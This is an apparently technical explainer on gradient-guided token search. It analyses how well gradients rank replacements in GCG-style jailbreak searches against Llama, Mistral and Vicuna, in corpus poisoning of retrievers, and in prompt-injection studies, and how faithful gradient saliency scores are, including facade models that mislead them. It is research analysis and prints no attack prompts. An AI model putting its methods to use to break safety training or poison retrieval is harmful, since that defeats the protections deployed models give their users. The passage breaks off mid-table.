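After 1,000 steps, the gradient was ahead by 12 points on Llama-3 and 26 on Llama-2. The paper's appendix gives 69.5% for the gradient on Llama-2, which would make that gap 32 points. The overlap scores would have suggested a larger benefit on Llama-3 than on Llama-2. On Mistral and Vicuna, almost every attack worked, so a large difference wasn't possible.

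A gradient step took 85% longer than a random one, so random search can do 925 steps in the time GCG needs for 500. Interpolating between the columns, random search would reach about 45% on Llama-3 after 925 steps, level with the gradient's 44.5%, but only about 36% on Llama-2, far below the gradient's 53.5%.

The 85% is surprisingly high. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so the gradient should add only about 1% to the computation in a step that tests hundreds of candidates. Much of the extra time probably comes from the implementation, and a more efficient one would bring the equal-time comparison closer to the equal-step one.

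The paper mainly proposes a different search, functional homotopy. It begins on copies of the model with weakened safety training and uses each result as the starting point for a less weakened copy, until it reaches the original model. With these good starting points, the gradient's advantage disappeared. Random token choices reached 76.5% on Llama-3 and 99.5% on Llama-2, while gradient-guided choices reached 77.5% and 99.0%.

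Even a perfect ranking of single replacements wouldn't guarantee finding the best input. Wang and colleagues prove that finding it is NP-hard for neural networks in general, so nobody knows a fast method that works in every case. They prove this by building a small network whose loss reaches a certain value only if the input solves a given logic puzzle. In the example above, ranking every single replacement exactly takes 640,000 runs, which is a lot of computation but possible, whereas there are 32,000^20 ways to fill all 20 positions. The replacement that lowers the loss most now can also lead to a text that no further single replacement improves.

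### How a poor ranking can speed up a search

Suppose one random replacement in a thousand lowers the loss, and each step tests 512 random replacements. The chance that at least one helps is $1 - 0.999^{512}$, or 40%. If three in a thousand replacements from the gradient's shortlist help, the chance rises to 79%, and the search makes progress about twice as often.

The gradient can make the search almost twice as fast even if it ranks tokens only slightly better than chance. If one token in a thousand helps, a vocabulary of 32,000 has 32 helpful tokens per position. A shortlist of 256 in which 0.3% of the tokens help contains, on average, fewer than one of those 32, and the gradient's overlap score would be less than 0.0001 above chance.

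How much the gradient helps also depends on how common helpful replacements are:

| Share of random replacements that help | Chance that 512 random tries include one | Same, with a shortlist three times as rich |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% | 14% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 79% |
| 1% | 99% | almost 100% |

If 1% of replacements help, random search finds one at nearly every step, so using the gradient helps little, though a shortlist with more helpful replacements may also contain larger improvements. This would explain why the gradient made no difference on Mistral and Vicuna, which are easy to attack, or in the functional homotopy searches, which start close to a solution. The shares in the table are illustrative because Wang and colleagues do not report the real ones.

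### A case where the ranking is good

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) compared estimated and true ranks on a different kind of model, a dense retriever. It turns queries and passages into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors best match the query's. The edits replaced tokens in a planted passage so that the retriever would return it for as many queries as possible. The replacement the gradient ranked first was the best one 9% of the time and among the ten best 58% of the time. With a vocabulary of about 30,000, a random choice would be among the ten best about 0.03% of the time.

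This is consistent with the scores near 0.5 for language models, because a ranking with a perfect top ten and everything else shuffled would score only 0.502. Nobody seems to have published the top-ten figure for a large language model. It may well be lower than the retriever's, because a retriever's output is a plain dot product, with no probabilities to level off near 0 or 1, and Su and colleagues average it over many queries, which should smooth out some of the curvature.

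The searches on retrievers show how much a good ranking helps. Each search made 2,000 replacement steps on a 30-token passage, with 150 candidates per step. One search drew its candidates at random. A HotFlip-style search chose a random position and took the 150 tokens the gradient ranked highest there. The search that Su and colleagues propose took the top five at each of the 30 positions. The table gives the share of test queries from Google's Natural Questions dataset for which the planted passage reached the top 20 results.

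| Retriever | Random tokens | Top 150 at one position | Top 5 at every position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | 80.2% | 91.1% | 92.5% |
| ANCE | 31.0% | 65.7% | 80.9% |
| DPR-nq | 1.7% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

The gradient helps most on the retriever of middling difficulty and least where nearly everything works or nearly everything fails, as expected from the arithmetic above. The gain from the second column to the third also shows that rank within the shortlist is informative here. If the token ranked 150th were as promising as the one ranked third, spreading the same number of trials over more positions should have helped much less. In a separate check on Contriever, Su and colleagues pooled the candidates from the three methods and found that the best one was in the every-position set more than 85% of the time and in the one-position set less than 13% of the time.

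### When random choice does as well or better

More recent experiments on language models give less support for ranking replacements by gradient. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while doing a task. On a Qwen model, GCG with random replacements did about as well as ordinary GCG and sometimes better. The paper suggests that the loss is too irregular for local slopes to help much, and cites RAILS, a gradient-free search that matched gradient-based ones at breaking safety training. Cardoso and colleagues, who studied text that activates a chosen direction inside a model, also found that helpful replacements were spread almost evenly over the gradient's ranks.

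The gradient did still worse in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025). The paper's search tests 512 candidates per step, with tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Drawing them from the gradient's top 256 instead lowered the attack success rate by 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 37 to 53, which is too large a gap to be noise. However, the two versions used different amounts of computation, and the judge was crude, since it counted any response without one of ten set refusal phrases as a success.

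An uninformative gradient can't explain a loss of that size, because a shortlist chosen without any information would be about as good as a random sample. The shortlisted tokens must have been worse than average, or too few. Having too few can hurt. Su and colleagues point out that the HotFlip-style search leaves the text unchanged when no candidate improves it. The gradient then stays the same, so when the search returns to that position it tests the same 150 tokens again, while a random search would draw new ones. The version of GCG in *Talking Nonsense* is less exposed to this problem because it adopts the best candidate in the batch even when the loss goes up.

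The shortlist can also be worse than average because the estimate favours distant tokens, as *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out about GCG. The estimated improvement is the length of the step multiplied by the slope in that direction, so a long step in a mediocre direction can score higher than a short step in the best one. If the slope is 1 in the steepest downhill direction, a token 1.5 units away in that direction scores 1.5. A token 4 units away at 60 degrees to it, where the slope is 0.5, scores 2 and ranks higher, for the same reason that "blue" came first in the soup example.

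*Large Language Models as Model Organisms for Human Associative Learning* (2025) reports what looks like this problem in work unrelated to attacks. The experimenters used a gradient-guided search to find pairs of tokens whose internal representations had a chosen degree of similarity. The search worked for the models' last layer, but for earlier layers, the tokens with the most negative gradients did not reliably lower the loss. The experimenters suspected that the steps were too large, so they excluded tokens whose predicted improvement exceeded a limit, and moved that limit closer to zero whenever a step failed to lower the loss enough.

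## What happens to the search when the gradient is changed

GCG uses the gradient only to propose replacements, so researchers can change the gradient alone and attribute any lasting difference in the results to the proposals. The most extreme change is to replace the gradient with random choice. Smaller changes can show which parts of the gradient the search depends on and how accurate the gradient has to be.

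### Weakening part of the gradient

Each layer of a transformer contains an attention module and a feed-forward module, and each module adds its output to its input. If $z_m$ is the input to module $m$ and $R_m$ is the module's computation, the result is $z_{m+1} = z_m + R_m(z_m)$. The path that carries $z_m$ forward unchanged is called the skip connection, and $R_m$ is called the residual module. In the backward pass, the gradient is also a sum of two parts, one through the skip connection and one through the residual module.

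*Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2024) halved the part of the gradient from every residual module. It left the forward pass unchanged, so the exact losses stayed correct. On Llama-2-7B-Chat with 100 harmful requests, the match rate (the share of requests for which the model's output exactly matched the chosen opening) rose from 54% to 72%, and the attack success rate rose from 38% to 62%. Multiplying by any factor from 0.3 to 0.9 helped. Reducing the skip-connection part instead brought both rates down to zero.

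Most of these searches shortlisted four tokens per position and tested 20 candidates per step, compared with 256 and 512 in standard GCG. The searches on Phi-3 shortlisted 64 and tested 160. The table gives match rates, and the last column is for searches that also used a second change to the gradient, described below.

| Model | Standard GCG | GCG, fewer candidates | Same, residual part halved | Same, both changes |
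|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60% | 54% | 72% | 87% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 37% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 95% | 73% | 93% | 94% |
| Phi-3-Mini | 70% | 60% | 75% | 81% |

On Llama-2-7B, the search did better with the altered gradient and 20 candidates than with the ordinary gradient and 512. On Llama-2-13B and Mistral, the altered gradient recovered most, but not all, of what the search lost by testing fewer candidates.

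By the chain rule, the full gradient is a sum over all the routes from the loss back to the token, and each route passes through some modules and skips the others. Halving every module's part multiplies a route through $j$ modules by $0.5^j$, so the weight of a route through ten modules, relative to a route through one, falls by a factor of 512. Halving the skip part instead raises this relative weight by a factor of 512. If $J$ is the module's matrix of slopes, then $0.5 + J = 0.5\,(1 + 2J)$, so halving the skip part is equivalent to doubling every module's part and shrinking the whole gradient, and the shrinking doesn't affect the ranking.

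This suggests one reason the change helps. A long route multiplies many slopes together, and each slope is accurate only near the old token, so errors can build up. The true gradient would still better predict the effect of a very small step, but changing a token is a large step.

Li and colleagues give a different explanation. They found that the two parts of the gradient point in conflicting directions in most blocks, with a negative cosine between them. Suppose the skip part predicts that a replacement will lower the loss by 3, and the module's part predicts a rise of 2. The full estimate is then a fall of 1, and halving the module's part makes it a fall of 2. This change improves the estimate only if the skip part's prediction is closer to the truth.

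To check that, they used a form of activation patching. They changed a random token in the attack text and recorded the resulting value at each skip connection and module. They then ran the original text again, inserted one of the recorded values, and measured the change in loss. Values from skip connections had much larger effects than values from modules. But we would expect this difference even if both gradients were equally accurate, because a skip connection carries everything the earlier layers have added up, while a module adds only one more term. A better check would compare each measured effect with the effect the gradient predicted.

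### Where the estimate becomes accurate

The second change replaces the gradient at one point in the middle of the model with a "directional guide", which is the difference between the model's internal state at the start of the search and its state now. Unlike the gradient, which gives the slope for a tiny step, the guide reflects a change that real token edits have produced.

Li and colleagues took an attack text found by GCG and computed the gradient at each layer. They then changed tokens at random many times, recording the new internal states and loss each time. They projected each state onto the gradient and measured how well the projection correlated with the loss. Because the gradient stays fixed, the projection equals the first-order estimate plus a constant, so this is also the correlation between estimated and exact effects.

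After the 14th of the model's 32 layers, the correlation was above 0.8. An estimate made at the input also has to account for the early layers, which probably cause much of its error. This is consistent with Zhang and Wang's finding that curvature in GPT-2 varied most along paths that started in the first layer. However, most random changes to an optimised text make it worse, so a high correlation across such changes doesn't show that the estimate can pick out the few replacements that would improve the text.

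The guide's correlation with the loss was never above 0.5 when measured over all positions together, and using it everywhere lowered the match rate from 54% to 44%. At single positions in the middle layer, the gradient correlated better with the loss at the last token of the prompt, and the guide correlated better at the tokens of the target phrase. Both correlations were very weak at the positions of the editable tokens. Li and colleagues therefore used the guide only at the first token of the target phrase, which raised the match rate to 70%.

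### Taking distance into account

To correct the estimate's bias towards distant tokens, *TAO-Attack* considers direction before distance. It first shortlists the tokens whose direction is closest to steepest descent, measured by the cosine

$$\frac{-g_i\cdot\delta}{\lVert g_i\rVert\,\lVert\delta\rVert}$$

where $\delta$ is the displacement from the old embedding to the new one. It then draws candidates from this shortlist at random, with higher odds for those with a larger estimated improvement.

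In the soup example, the cosines are 0.95 for "cold", 0.89 for "blue" and 0.45 for "hot". The best token, "cold", now ranks first, but "blue", which makes the loss worse, is still second. If the shortlist held two tokens, the second stage would bring back the old problem by drawing "blue" about 400 times as often as "cold" at the paper's default setting.

Dividing by distance also doesn't change the ranking when all the candidates are equally far away. A stronger correction would subtract a penalty that grows with the square of the distance. The paper's theoretical analysis includes such a penalty. It assumes a limit $M$ on the curvature, which guarantees an improvement of at least $-g_i\cdot\delta - \tfrac{M}{2}\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. For the soup loss, $M$ is 2 and the guaranteed improvements are 1 for "cold", 0 for "hot" and −3 for "blue", which is the true order. The search doesn't rank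 candidates by this quantity, and nobody knows $M$ for a real model.

The paper's ablations on Llama-2-7B-Chat test the new ranking separately from the other changes. I-GCG is a variant of GCG that can update several positions at once.

| Search | Attack success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 55% | 702 |
| GCG, drawing high estimates more often | 55% | 687 |
| GCG with direction first | 65% | 620 |
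| I-GCG | 65% | 582 |
| I-GCG with direction first | 75% | 496 |

The second row is a control that keeps GCG's shortlist and changes only how the search draws from it. Success stayed the same, so the ten-point gain comes from the new shortlist. The result also suggests that within GCG's shortlist, a higher estimate barely predicts which token is better, which fits what Cardoso and colleagues found.

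The gain is small. Every success rate in these ablations is a multiple of 5%, which suggests that there were 20 test requests and that the gain was two requests in each comparison. The loss function mattered more. With direction-first ranking, adding a penalty for refusals to the loss and simplifying the target text together raised success from 65% to 100%.

GlitchMiner (Wu and colleagues) deals with distance more directly by applying the estimate only to a token's 32 nearest neighbours and moving to one of them at each step. It searches for tokens where the model's next-token prediction is uncertain when the task is to repeat them.

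Charts by Wu and colleagues show that the search found far fewer faulty tokens when it applied the estimate to the whole vocabulary, and that results generally got worse as the neighbourhood grew. The search still worked when it took the single token with the best estimate instead of comparing the best eight. Wu and colleagues conclude that the estimate is accurate at short range.

The results have another possible explanation. Earlier work that the paper cites found that faulty tokens tend to cluster in embedding space and often have unusually short embeddings. A search that starts among them and moves only to near neighbours would find many more of them even if it ignored the gradient. A version that chose at random among the 32 neighbours would test this, but the ablations don't include one. Short embeddings are also close together, so the gradient estimate may well work better among these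 tokens than among ordinary ones, whose nearest neighbours are usually far away.

### Predicting the gradient instead of computing it

The search in *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* needs no backward pass because a linear formula predicts the gradient at each editable token from the model's internal state at layer 18. For the HarmBench test, the experimenters ran GCG on 80 requests and randomly changed single tokens in the results to make 16,640 texts, to which they fitted the formula. They then ran GCG for 25 steps with each kind of gradient.

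| Model and test set | Random text, no search | Exact gradient | Predicted gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 5.9% | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, JailbreakBench | 1.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% |
| Llama-2-7B, HarmBench | 8.1% | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Llama-2-7B, JailbreakBench | 6.0% | 21.0% | 21.0% |

The predicted gradient did about as well as the exact one in all four cases, and the confidence intervals overlap. On a third model, Qwen3-4B, the two reached 4.4% and 5.0% on HarmBench, and neither succeeded on JailbreakBench.

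The same study also attacked the embeddings directly, by moving them a short distance along the gradient instead of replacing tokens. The predictions did much worse in these attacks, which follow the gradient without comparing alternatives. In ten-step attacks on HarmBench, success fell from 72% to 19% on Qwen2.5-3B, from 49% to 15% on Llama-2-7B and from 36% to 4% on Qwen3-4B. One-step attacks lost less, probably because errors in the prediction add up over several steps. A rough gradient is evidently good enough to shortlist candidates that are then tested on the model, but much less adequate for attacks that follow it without such a test.

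The random baseline in the table fills the editable positions with random tokens once, so it shows only that random text rarely works. It doesn't show how GCG would do if it tested random replacements and kept the best, which is the comparison Wang and colleagues made. Without that comparison, the equal results could mean either that the prediction preserves what is useful in the gradient, or that the search succeeds mostly because of the exact checks and depends little on either gradient.

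The token search ran 1.5 to 3 times as fast with predictions. The saved arithmetic can't fully explain this speedup. The backward pass would have to take a third of the running time for a 1.5-fold speedup and two thirds for a threefold one, but *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) points out that testing the candidates takes most of GCG's time. Most of the difference probably comes from the software, as with the 85% longer steps that Wang and colleagues reported.

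### Optimising mixtures of tokens

Another way to avoid long jumps is to let each position hold a mixture of tokens, adjust the proportions gradually, and round to a single token at the end. Before rounding, the model's input at each position is the average of the tokens' embeddings, weighted by these proportions.

A mixture of tokens can have a lower loss than any of the tokens in it. In the soup example, "warm" has a loss of 4 and "blue" a loss of 7. A mixture of two thirds "warm" and one third "blue" has the embedding (0, 0), where the loss is 3. Rounding the mixture to the token with the largest share gives "warm" again, which returns the loss to 4.

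In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) measured the effect of rounding on the harmless task of making a model answer in German. Akar searched for 20 tokens that would put the model into the same internal state as a steering vector, a direction that changes the model's behaviour when added to its internal state. The search used either ordinary tokens, found with a version of GCG, or "soft" tokens, which can be any vector. Soft tokens worked for 97% of 30 prompts on Gemma-2-2B and 93% on Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 53% and 80% for ordinary tokens. When Akar rounded each soft token to the nearest ordinary one, none of the prompts produced an answer in German.

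A closer match to the target state did not always raise the success rate. With the steering vector at double strength on Qwen3-1.7B, soft tokens succeeded 70% of the time and ordinary tokens 97%. The soft tokens did worse because the model often returned nothing.

*Hard Prompts Made Easy* (2023) also notes that rounding a trained soft prompt to the nearest tokens badly damages its performance. *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) shows that we can learn little about what a soft prompt does from its nearest tokens. For each of five tasks, the researchers trained soft prompts to solve the task and also round to one of 62 texts chosen in advance. In four of the tasks, the prompts matched the chosen text almost word for word, and their accuracy fell by less than 2% in relative terms. The same text can therefore be nearest to soft prompts for entirely different tasks.

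A search can reduce the damage by rounding as it goes. Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, repeat these steps:

1. Adjust the proportions at every position along the gradient.
2. Move them to the nearest valid mixture, with no negative proportions and a total of 1.
3. Push each mixture towards fewer tokens.
4. Take the largest ingredient at each position, run the model on that text, and keep the text if it is the best so far.

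On Vicuna, this method succeeded for 87% of requests within 60 seconds each, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for an earlier method based on mixtures. It made 28 steps per second while GCG made 0.3, because it tests one text per step instead of hundreds. The timing favours it somewhat, because Geisler and colleagues ran it on 25 requests in parallel and divided the time among them.

The third step is meant to limit the rounding error, but it accounts for little of the gain. It lowered the average loss from 0.085 to 0.078, with a standard error of about 0.01 on each figure. Geisler and colleagues credit most of the improvement over the earlier method to how they represent mixtures. In one example, their method narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten, yet it sometimes ran for many steps without finding a better text. They conclude that effective texts are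 much harder to find than effective mixtures.

### Better estimates or more varied candidates

A changed gradient can help a search by predicting the exact effects of token changes more accurately, or by supplying different candidates when the search is stuck, even if those candidates are no better on average. Success rates alone don't show which of these happened.

In one attack from the predicted-gradient study, less accurate gradients succeeded more often. The attack took a single step on the embeddings of Qwen2.5-3B, and with the exact gradient it succeeded on 6% of HarmBench requests. Gradients predicted by a formula fitted to HarmBench had an average cosine of 0.39 with the exact gradient and succeeded on 13%. Those predicted by a formula fitted to JailbreakBench had an average cosine of 0.33 and succeeded on 21%.

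The experiments by Li and colleagues give some evidence that better estimates explain the improvement. With the number of candidates fixed, weakening one part of the gradient helped the search and weakening the other part ruined it. If any disturbance helped by adding variety, both changes should have helped. But the two changes have very different effects on long routes, and with 20 candidates per step even an uninformative gradient might have scored close to zero. *TAO-Attack*'s control rules out the method of drawing candidates as the cause of its gain, but it does not show whether the new shortlist contained better tokens or only different ones.

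Counting how many tokens on each shortlist lower the exact loss would test the estimate without relying on the search's final result. A second test would add random noise to the ordinary gradient until it differs from the original as much as the altered gradient does. If the noisy gradient helped as much as the altered one, variety would be the better explanation.

Repeated runs are also needed to confirm small differences between searches. Akar found that success on Gemma rose from 53% to 70% when the model's weights were stored with more digits, but the gain was no larger than the variation between runs with different random seeds. Comparisons across papers are even less reliable. In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) point out that new search methods usually come with their own models, settings and loss functions, so a reported gain may have little to do with the search itself. Their software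 lets researchers change one component at a time. They used it to compare 14 search methods with equal computation, and some little-used methods did better than the current defaults.

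## Saliency scores for input tokens

Investigators usually don't check saliency scores against the exact effects of changing tokens, as GCG does with its shortlists. They compute one score per token, shade the text by score, and treat the darkest words as the reason for the model's answer, so any error in the gradient's estimate carries over into the explanation.

### Three scores and the edits behind them

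Let $f$ be an output that is high when the model assigns high probability to its answer, such as the answer's log-odds, and let $g_i$ be the gradient of $f$ at position $i$.

**Gradient norm** is the length of $g_i$, so it has no sign. It measures how fast the output changes as the token's embedding moves in the direction of steepest change. That direction rarely leads to another token, so the norm doesn't predict the effect of any particular edit.

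**Gradient × input** is $e_i\cdot g_i$, the deletion estimate described earlier, with the zero vector as the baseline. Some methods multiply the two vectors entry by entry and take the length of the result instead of summing its entries. If the products are 3 and −3, the sum is 0 but the length is about 4.2, so this version doesn't predict the effect of an edit either.

**Integrated gradients** moves the embeddings of the whole text together from a baseline $b$ to their real values $e$, and averages the gradient along the way:

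$$\text{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i)\cdot\int_0^1 g_i\big(b + t(e-b)\big)\,dt$$

The scores of all the tokens add up to $f(e) - f(b)$, the exact effect of changing the whole input from the baseline to the text, but a single token's score is not the effect of editing that token. Almost every point on the path also corresponds to no actual text, because its vectors are not the embeddings of any tokens.

In this example, each word of the review "Not bad overall" has a single number as its embedding: $x = 1$ for "Not", $y = 3$ for "bad" and $z = 2$ for "overall". The model's positive score is $xy + 3z - z^2$, which is 5 for this review. The exact columns show how much the score drops after each edit.

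| Token | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | Exact drop, set to zero | Exact drop, one replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not | 3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 6 ("Very", at −1) |
| bad | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 ("dull", at 2) |
| overall | 1 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 0 ("really", at 1) |

The slope for "Not" equals $y$, which grows from 0 to 3 along the path and averages 1.5. Multiplying that average by the token's embedding, which is 1, gives an integrated gradient of 1.5.

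Gradient norm scores "Not" three times as high as "bad", although zeroing either word lowers the model's output by 3 points. Gradient × input is exact for those two words but has the wrong sign for "overall". Integrated gradients ranks "overall" first, although zeroing it lowers the output the least. The last column depends on the replacement words, so a single score per token can't match the effect of every possible replacement.

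### Deletion and insertion tests

A deletion test removes the highest-scoring tokens first. If the ranking is good, the model's answer changes early. An insertion test starts from an empty text and adds the tokens back in the same order, so the original answer returns early if the ranking is good. Some versions, such as the one in *DePass* (2025), mask tokens instead of removing them.

Huang and Chan (2026) ran both tests on Llama-3.1-8B in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*. They used film reviews (IMDb), single sentences from reviews (SST2) and yes/no questions about a paragraph (BoolQ). They removed or restored 5% of the tokens at a time and recorded how often the answer flipped. In the table, higher numbers are better for deletion and lower ones for insertion. Value Zeroing, in the last row, measures each token's effect by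 zeroing its representation and running the model.

| Ranking | Deletion: IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ | Insertion: IMDb | SST2 | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.177 | 0.287 | 0.229 | 0.172 | 0.258 | 0.209 |
| Gradient norm | 0.168 | 0.274 | 0.296 | 0.136 | 0.222 | 0.100 |
| Gradient × input | 0.193 | 0.306 | 0.296 | 0.129 | 0.202 | 0.101 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.169 | 0.282 | 0.285 | 0.128 | 0.217 | 0.114 |
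| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.346 | 0.249 | 0.083 | 0.175 | 0.190 |

In the deletion test on reviews, ranking tokens by gradient norm or integrated gradients did slightly worse than a random order. Gradient × input did better than random, but on IMDb it closed only about a fifth of the gap between random and Value Zeroing. In the insertion test, all three gradient rankings beat random on every dataset. Results on Mistral-7B were similar, except that in the SST2 deletion test gradient norm and gradient × input fell below random, while integrated gradients did not.

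A long review expresses its verdict many times, so restoring a few of the right words can be enough to recover the answer, but changing the answer by deletion requires finding nearly all of them. The results in *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) fit this explanation. The paper proposes a different scoring method and compares it with gradient-based and other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. All the other methods did much worse on IMDb, where many tokens carry the sentiment.

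On BoolQ, the gradient rankings beat Value Zeroing, even though Value Zeroing runs the model for every token. Value Zeroing may do worse because it zeroes one token at a time while the tests remove many together, so it can miss a fact that the paragraph states twice. Value Zeroing also took 45 seconds per film review, compared with 6.5 for integrated gradients and 0.6 for gradient × input.

Huang and Chan's main tests mask tokens at random, with odds set by the scores. The sufficiency test tends to keep high-scoring tokens and checks how well the model's output survives. The comprehensiveness test tends to remove them and checks how far the output moves. On Llama-3.1-70B, averaged over five datasets and with high numbers good in both columns, the results were:

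| Scores | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.510 | 0.377 |
| Gradient norm | 0.603 | 0.385 |
| Gradient × input | 0.595 | 0.372 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.601 | 0.366 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.619 | 0.416 |

The gradient scores clearly beat random on sufficiency and roughly tied with it on comprehensiveness. Raw attention weights, which need no gradient, did better on both. On the two smaller models, the advantage over random appeared mainly when the test kept more than half of the tokens. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context for these tasks or because the scores rank the wrong tokens highest.

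Part of the error might come from attention shifting to other tokens when some are removed. Huang and Chan repeated the tests on the smaller models with the attention weights frozen at their original values. If shifting attention were the main problem, freezing the weights should have helped the gradient scores relative to the random baseline, but it did not do so consistently.

### Learning the scores from real deletions

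Another way to score a text is to delete parts of it and fit a simple model to the results. *ContextCite* (2024) does this for the sources in a prompt, such as the sentences of a document. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure:

1. Remove a random subset of the sources and run the model.
2. Record how much the log-odds of the original response change.
3. Repeat with other random subsets.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the change from which sources are missing. Each source's weight is its score.

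*ContextCite* compared its learned scores with the gradient norm and gradient × input on Llama-3-8B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B, using two question-answering datasets. The learned scores were consistently better at finding the sources whose removal hurts the response most. They also better predicted the effect of removing a given set of sources, even with only 32 runs of the model.

The prediction test favours *ContextCite*, which learned its scores from the same kind of random removal. But the test also captures reasonably well what many users want to know. *ContextCite*'s 32 runs, however, take roughly ten times as much computation as a gradient.

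*AttriBoT* describes ways to approximate the exact effect of removing each source in turn, using less compute. One is to run a smaller model in place of the large one. The smaller the substitute, the less its scores matched the large model's.

### Why the yardstick is disputed

A model's output on a text with words removed may reveal little about how it processed the original. Feng and colleagues demonstrated this in 2018 by repeatedly removing the least important word from an input for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. One model gave the same answer when "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was cut to "did", and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. People could not make sense of the shortened inputs. Deletion tests give models similar inputs, so a drop in the output can result from the strangeness of the text as well as from the loss of evidence.

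A test can also favor a scoring method by removing less text for it. An older version of the random-masking test used the raw scores as the probability of keeping each word. On IMDb, random scores kept 80 words on average and gradient scores kept about 20, so random scores did better on the sufficiency test (0.132, compared with at most 0.089 for gradient scores). When Huang and Chan rescaled every method's scores to keep the same expected number of words, random scores came last on IMDb.

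Two exact measurements of a token's effect can produce nearly unrelated rankings. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* compared two such measurements on 100 chains of mathematical reasoning. The first zeroed a token's internal state and measured how far the answer's likelihood fell. The second copied the state into a run without any reasoning and measured how far the likelihood rose. The two rankings had an average correlation of −0.07, and their top 30% overlapped by 28%, about what would be expected by chance. An estimate that perfectly predicted one effect would therefore do about as well as chance at predicting the other.

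A method can therefore easily do well on one test and badly on the next. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) combines attention, curvature and the exact effect of masking each token. In its benchmark of ten methods, HETA came first and attention rollout, which traces attention weights through the layers, came last. *Tracing the Evidence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the same two methods on a model that reads images and text. On the MMStar dataset, with image and text tokens ranked together, HETA scored better on the deletion test, while attention rollout scored better on the insertion test, 0.501 to 0.489.

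Pramanik and colleagues' benchmark joins part of a story to a science passage that answers a question. Two language models labelled the words that support the answer. A method's score is the weight it gives those words minus the weight it gives the whole story. Integrated gradients scored between −0.28 and −0.41 on four models, but there was no random baseline for comparison. In a 50-token paragraph with 20 story tokens and 5 labelled ones, giving every token equal weight would score 0.1 − 0.4 = −0.3, which is within that range. HETA's published scores, from 4.25 to 5.10, should also be impossible, because the weights are supposed to add up to 1 and so no method can score above 1.

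Labels of this kind also don't measure faithfulness. *DMDINTEL* (Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov, 2026) compared integrated gradients and other methods with GPT-4.1's ranking of the words that should matter. Two human annotators broadly agreed with that ranking. But if a classifier relies on an irrelevant word, a faithful explanation has to highlight it and will score lower as a result.

### Planted shortcuts

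One way to address these disputes is to build a model for which the right explanation is known. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2022) inserted special tokens into part of a training set and made the label depend on them. If the trained model's predictions on new texts depend on these tokens, they must be among the most important in the input. Each saliency method can then be tested by how highly it ranks them, without deleting any tokens.

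The shortcuts ranged from a single token to a pair of tokens whose order determined the label. Bastings and colleagues tested them on BERT, a transformer that reads a whole text at once, and on an older type of network. Some of the most popular methods did poorly on even the simplest shortcut. On BERT, the gradient norm generally did well and gradient × input often did badly, even though, of the two, only gradient × input estimates the effect of a specific edit. The best method varied with the model and the shortcut, so Bastings and colleagues recommend repeating the test for each new combination of task and model.

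Finding a planted token is an easy test, because that token alone can decide the answer. A method that passes may still be unable to rank the many weak cues in an ordinary film review. Failure is more informative, because a method that misses a decisive token is unlikely to do better with subtle ones.

### Models trained to mislead the gradient

The gradient depends on the output at points that are not tokens, and the model's behavior on real text does not determine the output there. Someone who controls the model can therefore change the gradient without changing the output on any real text. In the "Not bad overall" example, every embedding is a whole number, so adding $\sin(2\pi z)$, which is zero at whole numbers, leaves the score the same for every token. But it adds about 6.3 to the slope at "overall". The gradient norm of that word rises from 1 to 5.3, the highest of the three, and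 its gradient × input goes from −2 to 10.6.

Junlin Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, manipulated the gradients of real networks. They trained a second network, which they called a facade, to have large gradients at words of their choice while barely affecting the output, then merged its layers with those of the target model. The merged model made nearly the same predictions as before, but its saliency maps highlighted irrelevant words, such as "the" and "of". The facade also distorted the results of input reduction and gradient-guided word replacement. The method worked on text classification, on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and on question answering.

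This trick doesn't work on effects measured by actually changing tokens, because a facade that doesn't change the model's predictions doesn't change those effects either. The experiment doesn't show that ordinary training produces misleading gradients by accident.

### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, prove that some saliency methods can be no better than guessing, even without anyone tampering with the model. The theorem covers methods with two properties:

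- Completeness: the scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline.
- Linearity: if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function.

Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular method that averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. The theorem also assumes that the model could be any member of a fairly rich class, a condition neural networks easily meet, and that the investigator draws conclusions from the scores alone.

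A case with one token shows why the theorem holds. Put the baseline at 0 and the token at 1, and consider two models:

| Model | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Integrated gradients | Output at 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $t$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
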